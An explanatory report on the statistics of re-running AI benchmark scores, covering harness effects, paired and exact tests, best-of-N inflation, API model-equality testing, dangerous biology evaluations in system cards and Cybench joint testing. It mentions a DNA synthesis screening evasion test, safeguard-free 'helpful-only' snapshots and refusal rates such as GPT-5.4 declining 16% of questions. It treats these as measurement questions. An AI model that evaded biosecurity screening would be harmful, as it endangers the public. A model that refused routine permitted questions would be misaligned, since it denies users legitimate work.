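OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of retaining reasoning and condensing long conversations on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch table for Astra nevertheless lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and that many news reports, including TNW's own, repeated the comparison without saying so. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%.

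Neither of Astra's scores is a mistake. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its developer's own tools. It now publishes and labels both scores.

### A gap that depends on the number of runs

Scores for the older GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are harder to judge by eye. An entry on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard gives it 83.4% ± 2.2 in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the 2.2-point margin is too wide to be one standard error and is probably a 95% interval. If the Terminus 2 score has a similar margin, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points. The 5.2-point gap is more than three times that, so the harness almost certainly made a difference.

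R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5 as 88.0%, 4.6 points above the best leaderboard score. If the 88.0% came from one run, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points and the gap could be chance. With three runs, it would be 1.8 points, making the gap 2.5 standard errors and hard to attribute to chance. One or two runs of 89 tasks can't give a score that rounds to 88.0%, but three can, with 235 successes in 267. This is reason to suspect a difference in setup, though the inference relies on the decimal place because OpenAI didn't publish the number of runs.

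### Paired comparisons

These calculations use the variation between runs. A reader with only two totals, such as 24 out of 40 and 16 out of 40, usually starts from the binomial formula, which also includes item-selection noise. Including that noise is right if the evaluators used different items. If they used the same ones, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and the effect should cancel in the difference between them.

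A paired comparison makes it cancel by subtracting the scores item by item. If s_A,i and s_B,i are the two scores on item i, then

SE_paired = √(Var(s_A,i − s_B,i) / n)

Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the model's average scores on an item over endless repeats under each evaluator's setup. When the model and setup are the same, x_A equals x_B on every item, so the covariance equals Var(x) and the item-selection noise disappears. If each evaluator runs every item once, the remaining variance is 2E[σ²]/n.

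If the setups differ, some items may be easier in one and some in the other, so part of the item-selection noise remains. That noise matters only for claims about new tasks, not for whether the two evaluators measured the same thing on these tasks.

Miller's example of pairing contains a slip. He takes two models whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, and says that pairing reduces the item-selection variance from 1/6 to 1/9. His formula gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. Because of this slip, he estimates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions instead of about 730.

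Pairing requires item-level results from both sides, and developers seldom publish theirs. Without those results, an outsider can run the test several times, estimate the variance due to chance, and assume the developer's runs have the same variance.

### Tests for small counts

Suppose a model solves none of 20 dangerous tasks in the developer's run and 4 of 20 different tasks in an outsider's run. The usual formula gives the difference a standard error of √(0 + 0.2 × 0.8/20), or 8.9 points, so the 20-point gap is 2.2 standard errors and p is 0.025. But the formula wrongly assigns no sampling noise to the developer's zero, just as it gives a perfect score an error bar of zero width.

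Fisher's exact test avoids this by asking how the successes could have been divided. There were 4 successes in 40 attempts. If they had fallen at random, the chance that all 4 would land among the outsider's 20 is

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 5.3%

The opposite result, with all four in the developer's run, is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 10.6%. An evaluator using the usual 5% threshold would report a contradiction with only one of the two methods.

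A Bayesian evaluator can calculate the probability that one true rate is higher than the other by drawing thousands of pairs of values, one from each rate's posterior distribution, and counting how often the second value is larger. With uniform priors, the posteriors here are Beta(1, 21) and Beta(5, 17), and the probability that the outsider's rate is higher is 97.6%.

This figure is easy to misuse for a re-run. Separate uniform priors treat the two rates as unrelated, which makes sense for two different models but not for two measurements of the same one. An evaluator who starts with a 50% probability that the rates are identical, and keeps a uniform prior for their value, reaches only a 64% probability that they differ, because the data favour a difference by less than 2 to 1.

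Bowyer and colleagues used simulated tests with 3 to 100 items to check these methods for comparing two models. On small tests, the usual interval for a difference contained the true value far less often than it should have. Fisher's test can be turned into an interval for the odds ratio, (θ_A/(1 − θ_A)) / (θ_B/(1 − θ_B)), where θ_A and θ_B are the true rates. This interval has guaranteed coverage but was much too wide on small tests. Bayesian intervals for both the difference and the odds ratio had close to the right coverage at every test size.

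Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis that begins with the extreme prior belief that one model is perfect and the other always fails. This equivalence, a result from 1969, helps explain why the test is so cautious.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that answered the same items, usually with positively correlated results. All the non-Bayesian methods, including the usual paired formula, did badly on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian method that estimates the two rates and their correlation together. They consider the simpler method, which ignores the pairing, a reasonable substitute, although its intervals are wider. As in their simulations of single scores, they drew the true rates from the Bayesian methods' own prior.

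### Forty items of evenly spread difficulty

Take a test with 40 items whose difficulty for the model is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, so that the variance is 1/12 from item selection and 1/6 from chance. Two evaluators run the same model in the same setup, once each, on the same items. The standard error of the difference is

√(2 × (1/6) / 40) = 9.1 points

To be significant at the 5% level, the gap must exceed 1.96 times this standard error, or 17.9 points, which means a difference of at least eight items. If each evaluator averages ten runs, the chance variance per item falls to 1/60 and the threshold to 5.7 points. If the evaluators use different sets of 40 items from the same source, the gap also includes item-selection noise. The standard error for single runs then rises to √(2 × (1/4)/40), or 11.2 points, and the threshold to 21.9 points.

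Now suppose the outsider's setup really does lower the score by 5 points. The power of a comparison is its probability of detecting a real difference like this one. Detecting it with 80% power takes K runs from each evaluator, where

K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (1/6) / (40 × 0.05²) = 26.2

which rounds up to 27.

| Design | Gap needed for significance | Power to detect a true gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
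| Same items, one run each | 17.9 points | 9% |
| Same items, 10 runs each | 5.7 points | 41% |
| Same items, 27 runs each | 3.4 points | 81% |
| Different items, one run each | 21.9 points | 7% |
| Different items, unlimited runs | 12.7 points | 12% |

If the two evaluators use different sets of 40 items, extra runs can never give 80% power to detect a 5-point gap. Item selection alone leaves a standard error of √(2 × (1/12)/40), or 6.5 points, and 80% power requires 1.8 points or less. Each evaluator would need about 520 items with unlimited runs, or about 1,570 with one run.

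The choice of test matters most when a result is near the threshold. Suppose the model solved 24 of the 40 items in the developer's single run and 16 in the outsider's. It solved 13 items in both runs, 11 only in the developer's, 3 only in the outsider's, and 13 in neither.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Usual formula, unpaired | p = 0.07 |
| Fisher's exact test, unpaired | p = 0.12 |
| Bayesian, unpaired, uniform priors | 96% probability that the developer's rate is higher |
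| Usual formula, paired | p = 0.025 |
| Exact test, paired | p = 0.057 |

McNemar's exact test for paired results uses only the 14 items on which the runs disagree. If there were no real difference, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either run. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would then be 5.7%.

The paired methods suit this case because the items are the same, but their p-values fall on opposite sides of 5%, so it makes sense to run the test again. If ten runs each gave the same averages of 60% and 40%, the gap would be almost seven standard errors and the choice of method wouldn't matter.

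### When a non-significant gap counts as agreement

The single-run comparison in the first table would miss a real 5-point difference about nine times out of ten. An evaluator who reports "no significant difference" from it has learned very little, because making fewer runs makes that result more likely.

To claim agreement, the evaluator has to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. They then calculate an interval for the difference and claim agreement only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Evaluators conventionally use a 90% interval, which allows a 5% risk of error at each end.

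For Astra on Terminal-Bench, the difference between the Artificial Analysis and OpenAI scores is 1.2 points with a standard error of 2.3, so the 90% interval runs from about −3 to +5 points. We can therefore conclude that the scores agree to within about 5 points, but not that they agree to within 2 points, even though the observed gap is smaller than that.

On the 40-item test, each evaluator needs about 29 runs to have an 80% chance of showing that the scores agree to within 5 points, if there is no real difference. With ten runs each, the evaluator could claim agreement only if the observed gap were less than about a quarter of a point.

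The right margin depends on how the score will be used. If a developer has promised new safeguards at 50% and reports 30%, a margin of 10 points may be good enough. If it reports 48%, a 2-point difference could change the decision. An outsider concerned only that the developer's score is too low can test in one direction and use 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, but has to decide this before seeing the results.

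### Twenty re-runs and one false alarm

If outsiders re-run twenty correctly reported scores and test each difference at the 5% level, they should expect about one to be significant by chance. The probability of at least one such false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the comparisons are independent.

If all twenty outsiders compare their results with the same published run, the alarms tend to cluster. A published score that is unusually high or low by chance can then appear to contradict many of their results, and the outsiders may wrongly treat these contradictions as independent confirmations of each other.

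One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. With twenty, each gap must exceed 3.02 standard errors, which raises the threshold on the 40-item test from 5.7 to 8.7 points when each side makes ten runs. The higher threshold also makes real differences harder to detect. Another remedy is to repeat only the comparisons that were significant, with new runs from both sides. A gap that arose by chance has a 5% probability of being significant again, while a difference in setup should reappear.

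### Why a best score falls on re-run

Suppose a developer runs the 40-item test ten times and publishes the highest score. The standard deviation of a single run is √((1/6)/40), or 6.5 points. The best of ten results from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about 10 points too high. With the best of five, it will be about 7.5 points too high.

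When the reported score is the best of ten runs, a single re-run will usually score lower. Ignoring ties, it has a one in eleven chance of scoring higher, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest. Reporting the best run also raises the significance test's probability of a false alarm from 5% to about 14% at the 17.9-point threshold.

Choosing between settings has a similar effect. OpenAI's launch table reports "the maximum at any effort", and ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort levels. If all six levels were equally good on Terminal-Bench and OpenAI ran each five times, reporting the highest-scoring level would add about 1.8 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because the levels differ in ability and the highest will often score best for that reason rather than by chance.

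The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is the highest of six Provider Adapter scores that average 98.3%. A re-run at the same effort level might well score slightly below 99.9% without contradicting the reported score. Reporting the highest of the six adds a point or two, while the harness accounts for at least 36 points.

A developer can avoid the problem by publishing the average of all runs. To report the best setting, it can use one set of runs to choose the setting and a new set to measure the score. An outsider who knows only that a score was the best of several should ask how many there were before calling a lower result a contradiction.

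### Whether an API serves the stated model

Any company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on a range of hosts, running the 30 problems of AIME 2025 32 times on each. Several hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Microsoft's Azure had 80.0%. With 32 runs, the noise is too small to explain a 13-point gap. Azure was serving the right weights, but Microsoft traced the shortfall to an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort and used the medium setting for every request, even when customers asked for high.

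Comparing test scores is an inefficient way to find such faults, because a score reduces each long answer to right or wrong. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the answers themselves. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model and collects several answers from each. If both are the same model with the same settings, two answers from different sources should be about as similar as two from the same source. The tester measures how far the samples depart from this, then repeats the calculation with the source labels shuffled to see how large a departure chance would produce.

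Their test had a median power of 77% against changes such as compressed weights, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They applied it to commercial APIs offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of the 31 services gave answers with a different distribution from those of the weights Meta had released. An evaluator using one of those 11 services is not measuring quite the same model Meta released, though the difference doesn't show that the service is worse.

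Like the token-by-token test by Karvonen and colleagues, the method needs a trusted copy of the weights, but not a shared seed. With a closed model, an outsider can instead save a large sample of answers on the day of the first evaluation and use it as the reference later. That can reveal whether the service has changed since that day, but not whether it ever matched the model the developer tested.

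### The o3 scores on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 and said it had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%.

Noise can't account for the 15-point gap between the two scores. OpenAI's score came from an earlier version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, and Epoch AI's came from a later one with 290. Even if the two sets had no problems in common, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.25 × 0.75/180 + 0.1 × 0.9/290), or 3.7 points, which is about a quarter of the gap.

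Several of the earlier checks fail here. Epoch AI said the gap might come from the different problems, a stronger harness at OpenAI, or more compute during the test. OpenAI had said in December that its score used high-compute settings. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before the announcement, also said the released version was a different model, and OpenAI said it had optimized the release for everyday use and speed.

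Because these things changed together, we can't tell from the two totals how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require more runs that change one thing at a time, such as the released model on the original 180 problems, first with the ordinary computing budget and then with the larger one. The December model would also have to be run on the same test, which only OpenAI could have arranged.

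## Biology tests in developers' system cards

Developers usually compare a model's score on tests of dangerous biology skills with a threshold, such as a fixed number or the performance of human experts. Noise matters most when the score is close to the threshold. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 on a virology task where the company counts anything above 0.80 as a notable capability. If that score were the fraction of questions answered correctly, more than 100,000 independent answers would be needed to show that the true value was above 0.80.

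Anthropic published the score in the model's system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and safety testing.

### The tests for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the second if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic ran three automated tests for the first threshold and two for the second. In the table, "not stated" means the card's biology section gives no figure.

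| Test | Items | Runs | Uncertainty given | Result and comparison value | Access to items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology | 2 tasks | Not stated | None in the text | 0.802 and 0.872, against 0.80 | Not stated |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Not stated | Not stated | None in the text | 0.59, against an expert average of 0.221 | Shared among major developers |
| DNA synthesis screening evasion | 10 targets | Not stated | None in the text | 7 of 10, against 10 of 10 | Not stated |
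| RNA sequence design | 1 task | 8 | Range across runs | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Private |
| Capsid packaging prediction | 1,000 sequences | 8 per condition | Spread across runs | Above a specialised protein model | Private |

Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for details of the first three tests. For the last two, the spread across eight runs reflects only the randomness in the model's attempts, not variation from the choice of test items.

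To estimate the most the model can do, Anthropic tested several snapshots of it, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. Like reporting the best of several runs, this tends to inflate the score. If three snapshots were equally good, the highest of their scores would average about 0.85 standard errors above the true value. The highest scores on two tests may also come from different snapshots, so perhaps no single snapshot would get all the results in the table.

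The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 covered a different mix of tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) lists a set of long virology tasks, a version of VCT, part of the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, and three others, including a private set of 33 questions. For VCT, Anthropic gave the human experts' score but no labelled confidence interval.

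### Why the sets are small and private

Few people can write or check the hardest questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that developed VCT, has a 96-question test, World Class Biology, which covers knowledge that it says only a handful of experts have. The experts who provide the human comparison often answer only some of the questions on SecureBio's tests.

Marking also takes a lot of expert time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and illustrates it with invented examples. In one, three experts mark each answer, each spending an average of eight minutes on a question. At that rate, marking ten runs of a 33-question test would take 132 hours of expert time. A developer that has to finish its tests before a launch has good reason to do fewer runs.

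Developers keep test questions private partly because they or their answers could help someone make a weapon. Published questions can also end up in a later model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing a single example with the sensitive parts removed, which gives readers an idea of the difficulty with little risk of contamination.

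A re-run is much less informative when the developer keeps its test questions private. An outsider who can't get the developer's 33 questions has to use others, and the choice of questions adds noise to the comparison. If the model's true score is 80% and each side runs its own 33 questions once, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.16/33), or 9.8 points. The two scores would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

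VCT is an exception. Major labs share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card, as quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*.

### 26 correct answers out of 33

Suppose a model answers 26 of 33 questions correctly and the threshold is 80%. The score is 78.8%, just under the threshold, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 62% to 89%, so the model's true accuracy could be well below the threshold or well above it.

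The developer still has to decide whether to treat the model as having reached the threshold, and there are three simple rules it could use:

- Under a point-estimate rule, the score itself has to reach 80%, which takes 27 correct answers.
- Under a lower-bound rule, the whole interval has to lie above 80%, which takes 31.
- Under an upper-bound rule, the developer treats the model as having reached the threshold unless the whole interval lies below 80%. With 22 correct answers or more, it doesn't.

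The table shows how often each rule would lead the developer to treat the model as having reached the threshold, using exact binomial probabilities.

| True score | Lower bound (31 or more) | Point estimate (27 or more) | Upper bound (22 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 9% | 73% |
| 80% | 3% | 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 35% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The lower-bound rule misses a model with a true score of 90% about two times in three, so the developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. The upper-bound rule almost never misses such a model, but it requires safeguards for a model with a true score of 70% about three times in four, which costs money and blocks legitimate research. With the point estimate, both errors are fairly rare for models ten points from the threshold, but a model exactly on the threshold is about equally likely to score above or below it.

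Only a larger test reduces both errors at once. The test would need about 137 questions for the upper-bound rule to clear a 70% model four times in five.

Anthropic's practice for its first threshold resembles the upper-bound rule. According to the *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so it applied the stricter safeguards. It also treated some later models as having reached the first threshold without being sure, and it protects Opus 5 in the same way. The safeguards therefore didn't depend on the 0.802 score, and a score of 0.79 would presumably have led to the same ones.

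The rule matters more when a developer wants to show that a model lacks a capability. In one invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that the capability is absent. On a test with 48 right-or-wrong questions, 28 correct answers (58%) would fall below that threshold, but the Wilson interval extends up to 71%. The whole interval lies below 60% only if the model gets 22 or fewer right.

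A threshold at the top of the scale has the opposite bias. On the DNA screening test, Anthropic's lower level of concern requires success on all ten targets. If a model had a 90% chance on each target and the outcomes were independent, it would succeed on all ten in 35% of runs. Reporting the best of several snapshots partly offsets this bias.

### Comparison values that are also estimates

A threshold based on human performance has its own sampling error. For the RNA test, Anthropic's first threshold is the 75th percentile of scores from 57 experts. If they are a random sample, the 95% interval for the true 75th percentile runs from about the 36th-lowest to the 50th-lowest score. A model whose average score falls in that range may or may not be better than three quarters of such experts.

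Anthropic's second mark for the same test is the top score among the 57, which probably includes some luck too, so it is a demanding standard for the model's average over eight attempts.

When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on World Class Biology, the model outscored every expert except one, whose score was based on an extremely small sample of two questions.

These errors don't matter if the gap between the model and the experts is large enough. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on VCT, 37 points above the expert average. SecureBio says VCT has 322 questions, so the standard error of the model's score is at most 2.7 points if Anthropic used them all. Even a large error in the expert average wouldn't close the gap.

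However, the people and the model have to take the same test. VCT has an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer, and a harder one, in which it has to identify every correct answer. OpenAI used the easier version for o3 and its predecessor o1, and both scored 59%. On the harder version, SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. The experts took the harder version, so comparing their average with a model's score on the easier one makes the model look better than it should. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling, which would explain why both models scored the same on it.

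### Who marks the answers

For o3, OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, as an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. The answers are now harder to guess, but someone has to judge them instead of checking them against an answer key, and two evaluators can give different marks to the same text.

Suppose two experts mark the same 33 answers. They agree on 30, and on the other three only the more lenient expert accepts the answer. One passes 24 answers and the other 27, so the scores are 73% and 82%, on opposite sides of an 80% threshold. Most people would call this good agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

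κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts agreed on 30 of 33 answers, or 91%. If each expert had passed the same number of answers but chosen them at random, they would have agreed 64% of the time, so κ is 0.74. Neither figure shows that one expert is consistently more lenient.

Such a difference in strictness is a difference in setup when an outsider uses another grader. McCaslin and colleagues point out that language models used as graders have their own biases, and can favour answers they recognise as coming from models of the same family. A developer that grades with its own model may therefore get a higher score than an outsider who grades the same answers with another company's model.

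Anthropic warns that results on three of the DNA screening test's criteria vary between models because of how the test is graded, so it isn't confident that a difference in scores on this test means a difference in real ability.

Regrading saved answers is harder for biology tests than for Terminal-Bench, because the biology answers may be too hazardous to share. A trusted third party might have to regrade them.

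### Refusals and filters

An outsider who reruns a developer's biology test may be testing the same model under different restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the two names for one model with different safeguards. The publicly available Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain biology tasks, so a low score on Fable 5.1 may reflect those safeguards rather than what the model knows.

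When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had better access than the public because the biology filter on OpenAI's API was off, though the model itself could still refuse. SecureBio ran each of these four tests at least ten times.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5's score | Answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 52.0% ± 0.3 | 0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not stated | 56.2% ± 0.5 | 0 |
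| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Not stated | 64.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | 96 | 53.2% ± 0.6 | 4.9% |

SecureBio doesn't state in its text what the ± covers, but 0.3 points is far too small to include uncertainty from the choice of questions. If it is the standard error over ten runs of 322 right-or-wrong questions, chance accounts for 3,220 × 0.003², or 0.029, of the total variance of 0.250, and differences between questions account for the other 0.221. Averaging over ten runs reduces the chance variance to 0.0029. The standard error for virology skill in general is then √((0.221 + 0.0029)/322), or 2.6 points, almost nine times the figure in the table.

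Whether GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 scores higher on World Class Biology depends on how refusals are scored. SecureBio calculates a "refusal-corrected" score, which excludes refused questions. GPT-5.4 scores 57.2% by this method, higher than GPT-5.5, but it refused about 16% of the questions. If each refusal counted as zero, GPT-5.4 would score about 48% and GPT-5.5 at least 50.6%.

Neither rule gives the score GPT-5.4 would get if it answered everything. That score would be 48% if it got all the refused questions wrong and 64% if it got them all right. A confidence interval around 57.2% doesn't cover this uncertainty, because a model doesn't refuse questions at random. It probably refuses the most hazardous ones, which may also be harder or easier than the rest. Anthropic's older Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so its high corrected score, which covers only the questions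 it answered, is weak evidence of how it would do on the full test.

Another problem with counting refusals as zero is that a refused answer may still be partly correct. On several tasks for AI agents, GPT-5.5's raw accuracy was higher than the share of attempts it didn't refuse.

A developer can avoid most refusals by testing a helpful-only version, as Anthropic did with Opus 5. But McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than those without, possibly because the extra training that removes refusals also damages other abilities. Taking the higher of the two versions' scores, as Anthropic does, allows for this.

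An outsider re-running the test should record refusals separately from wrong answers and ask whether the developer had filters switched on. If the developer shares results for each item, the two sides can compare scores on the items the public model answered. Without those results, a low score from the public model doesn't contradict a high one from the developer.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

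STREAM, the standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues in August 2025, has 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Most criteria have a minimum level, worth half a point, and a fuller level, worth a full point. The criteria cover only reporting quality, so a developer can get a high mark for a clear account of a bad test.

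Several criteria provide the information a reader needs to calculate an error bar or plan a re-run:

- **Items.** The developer states how many items it used. If it used only part of a longer test, it also gives the full number and explains how it chose the subset.
- **Runs and uncertainty.** It gives a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, along with representative statistics such as the mean or maximum.
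- **Grading.** For human graders, it describes their qualifications, the marking process and their level of agreement. For a model grader, it names the model and says whether anyone checked its marks against those of people or another grader.
- **Model version and safeguards.** It says which version it tested, how that differs from the released one, and which safeguards were active.

When a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the card.

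Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score three cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually, two of the researchers scored each test independently. The group then settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each card at least partially met for a given test.

| Card and test | Criteria met at least partially |
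|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partially met by at least one card, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No card met the other seven, which included giving example questions and full details of how the developer had prompted the model. For VCT, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but not the human experts' score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' score but no labelled confidence intervals. No card gave both, and a reader needs both to judge whether a model is better than the experts.

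Reed and colleagues caution that three cards from a few months may not be typical, and their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time. The Opus 5 card gives the number of attempts for its two newest tests but refers readers to earlier cards for the older ones. Those references earn no credit under STREAM, which counts only what appears in the card itself.

### Judging on several tests together

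Developers can reply that an uncertain result on one small test matters little because they don't rely on any single test. Anthropic, for example, bases its conclusions on all its automated tests and on other evidence. Reed and colleagues accept that developers can have good reasons for such holistic judgements while the science of testing is young.

Combining tests narrows the uncertainty if their errors are independent. If m tests have the same standard error s, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the standard error of their average is

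s × √((1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m)

A 33-question test with a true score of 80% has a standard error of 7.0 points. The average of four such tests has a standard error of 3.5 points if their errors are independent and 5.5 points if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, averaging more tests cannot bring the standard error below 4.9 points.

Errors from sampling noise and the choice of items are largely independent between tests with different questions. Errors are correlated when the tests share a cause of error, such as a harness that gives the model too little time, a lenient grader, or the model's tendency to refuse hazardous questions. If every test in a card runs on the same harness, a fault in it can lower all the scores together, and their agreement is then no evidence that they are right. Better models also tend to score higher on every test, which shows that the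 tests measure related abilities, not that their errors have a common cause.

An average is also the wrong summary if each test measures a different skill that a weapon-maker would need. Anthropic calls its RNA and capsid tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so a high score on one can't make up for a clear failure on the other. The developer then has to decide whether one high score is enough for concern or all of them have to be high. Suppose it runs five independent 33-question tests with the point-estimate rule. If one high score is enough, a model with a true score of 70% on every test would raise concern 39% of the time, compared with 9% for a single test. If all five have to be high, a model with a true score of 90% on every test would raise concern 81% of the time, compared with 96% for a single test. If the tests' errors were perfectly correlated, five tests would give the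 same rates as one.

In deciding whether Opus 5 reached the second threshold, Anthropic gave considerable weight to evidence other than the automated biology tests. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on those tests, and sometimes slightly better, but Anthropic judged it the less capable of the two in this area and concluded that it didn't reach the threshold. Anthropic cited a 24-hour protein-design project in which each model had to produce 30 designs. Mythos 5 made one attempt and delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 made two attempts, at different effort settings, and delivered 17 designs in one and none in the other.

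This comparison is statistically weaker than any of the tests in the card. If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three attempts succeeded, the successful one would be Mythos 5's a third of the time. Anthropic also relies on its observation that Opus 5 repeatedly got stuck checking its own work during the attempts. That may be a real weakness, but three attempts can't show how often it would occur or whether the released model still has it.

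Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance which combination of results would make them rate the risk higher, while remaining free to change their minds. Anthropic already publishes a mark for each test but doesn't say how it would combine the results. If developers published this, readers could at least work out how likely noise was to change the conclusion.

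## Cyber tests with forty tasks and with one

Cybench is a public set of 40 computer-security exercises from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants exploit a weakness in a program or system to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. *Cybench* (2024) presented it as the first framework with open-source, professional-level exercises. A submitted flag is either right or wrong, so two evaluators can't disagree about grading as they can with open-ended biology questions. Their scores may still differ because they allowed different numbers of attempts or tokens, or left out exercises that wouldn't run on their machines.

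### The joint testing exercise

Members of the International Network measured the effect of several such choices in 2025. The EU's AI Office, Australia and the UK AI Security Institute ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two open-weight models, labelled E and F, made ten attempts at each Cybench task and at each of 79 tasks from Intercode, an easier benchmark. The temperature was 0.7 and each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens.

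The three members used this shared baseline to make their setups consistent, and then each varied different settings. The results compare those settings, so they don't measure how much two institutes' scores would differ on the same test.

The choice of benchmark affected the solve rate more than any setting did. In runs at temperature 1.0, Model E solved 10.5% of its Cybench attempts and 67.5% of its Intercode attempts, and Model F solved 8.2% and 56.5%.

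Raising the temperature hurt only Model E. Its average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while its number of distinct tool calls rose by 142%. Model F's settings excluded unlikely tokens at every step, which may be why temperature affected it less. The list of key findings at the end of the cyber results instead has Model F declining and Model E largely unaffected, and the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* repeats this. The detailed analyses show the decline in Model E, so the list is probably wrong.

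Doubling the token limit to 5 million made almost no difference, even though Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Seah and colleagues also estimated the scores at lower limits without running anything again, by recording how many tokens each attempt had used and counting a success only if it fitted within the lower limit. An outside evaluator whose token limit was higher than the developer's can use the same method to compare the two scores. The method can't estimate scores at a higher limit, because nobody knows whether a stopped attempt would have succeeded with more tokens.

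Seah and colleagues report that the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts but changed little between five and ten. Whether this holds for a re-run depends on which uncertainty the evaluator cares about. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulties, going from five attempts to ten reduces the standard error for general skill by only 7%, because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks. For a re-run on the same tasks, it reduces the standard error by 29%.

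The same distinction may explain a result about prompts. When the researchers asked Model E to reason in more detail, its Intercode average fell from 67.5% to 62.0%. Under the new prompt, its score had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between attempts. If the standard deviation was the same under the old prompt, the drop is about 2.7 standard errors on those 79 tasks. But an analysis of both models and both benchmarks together, using the UK institute's statistical package HiBayES, showed no significant effect of prompts.

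Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. Each model failed all ten of its attempts at one task, and in the attempt the researchers examined, the agent couldn't download a file that they could open in an ordinary web browser. The instructions for another task gave the wrong file name, which caused four attempts out of ten to fail. An evaluator who fixed these faults would probably get a higher score.

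### Pass@1 and pass@5 from the same attempts

An evaluator with ten attempts at a task can estimate pass@k for any k up to ten. If c of n attempts succeeded, the unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The formula therefore gives the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With 3 successes in 10 attempts,

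pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 30%

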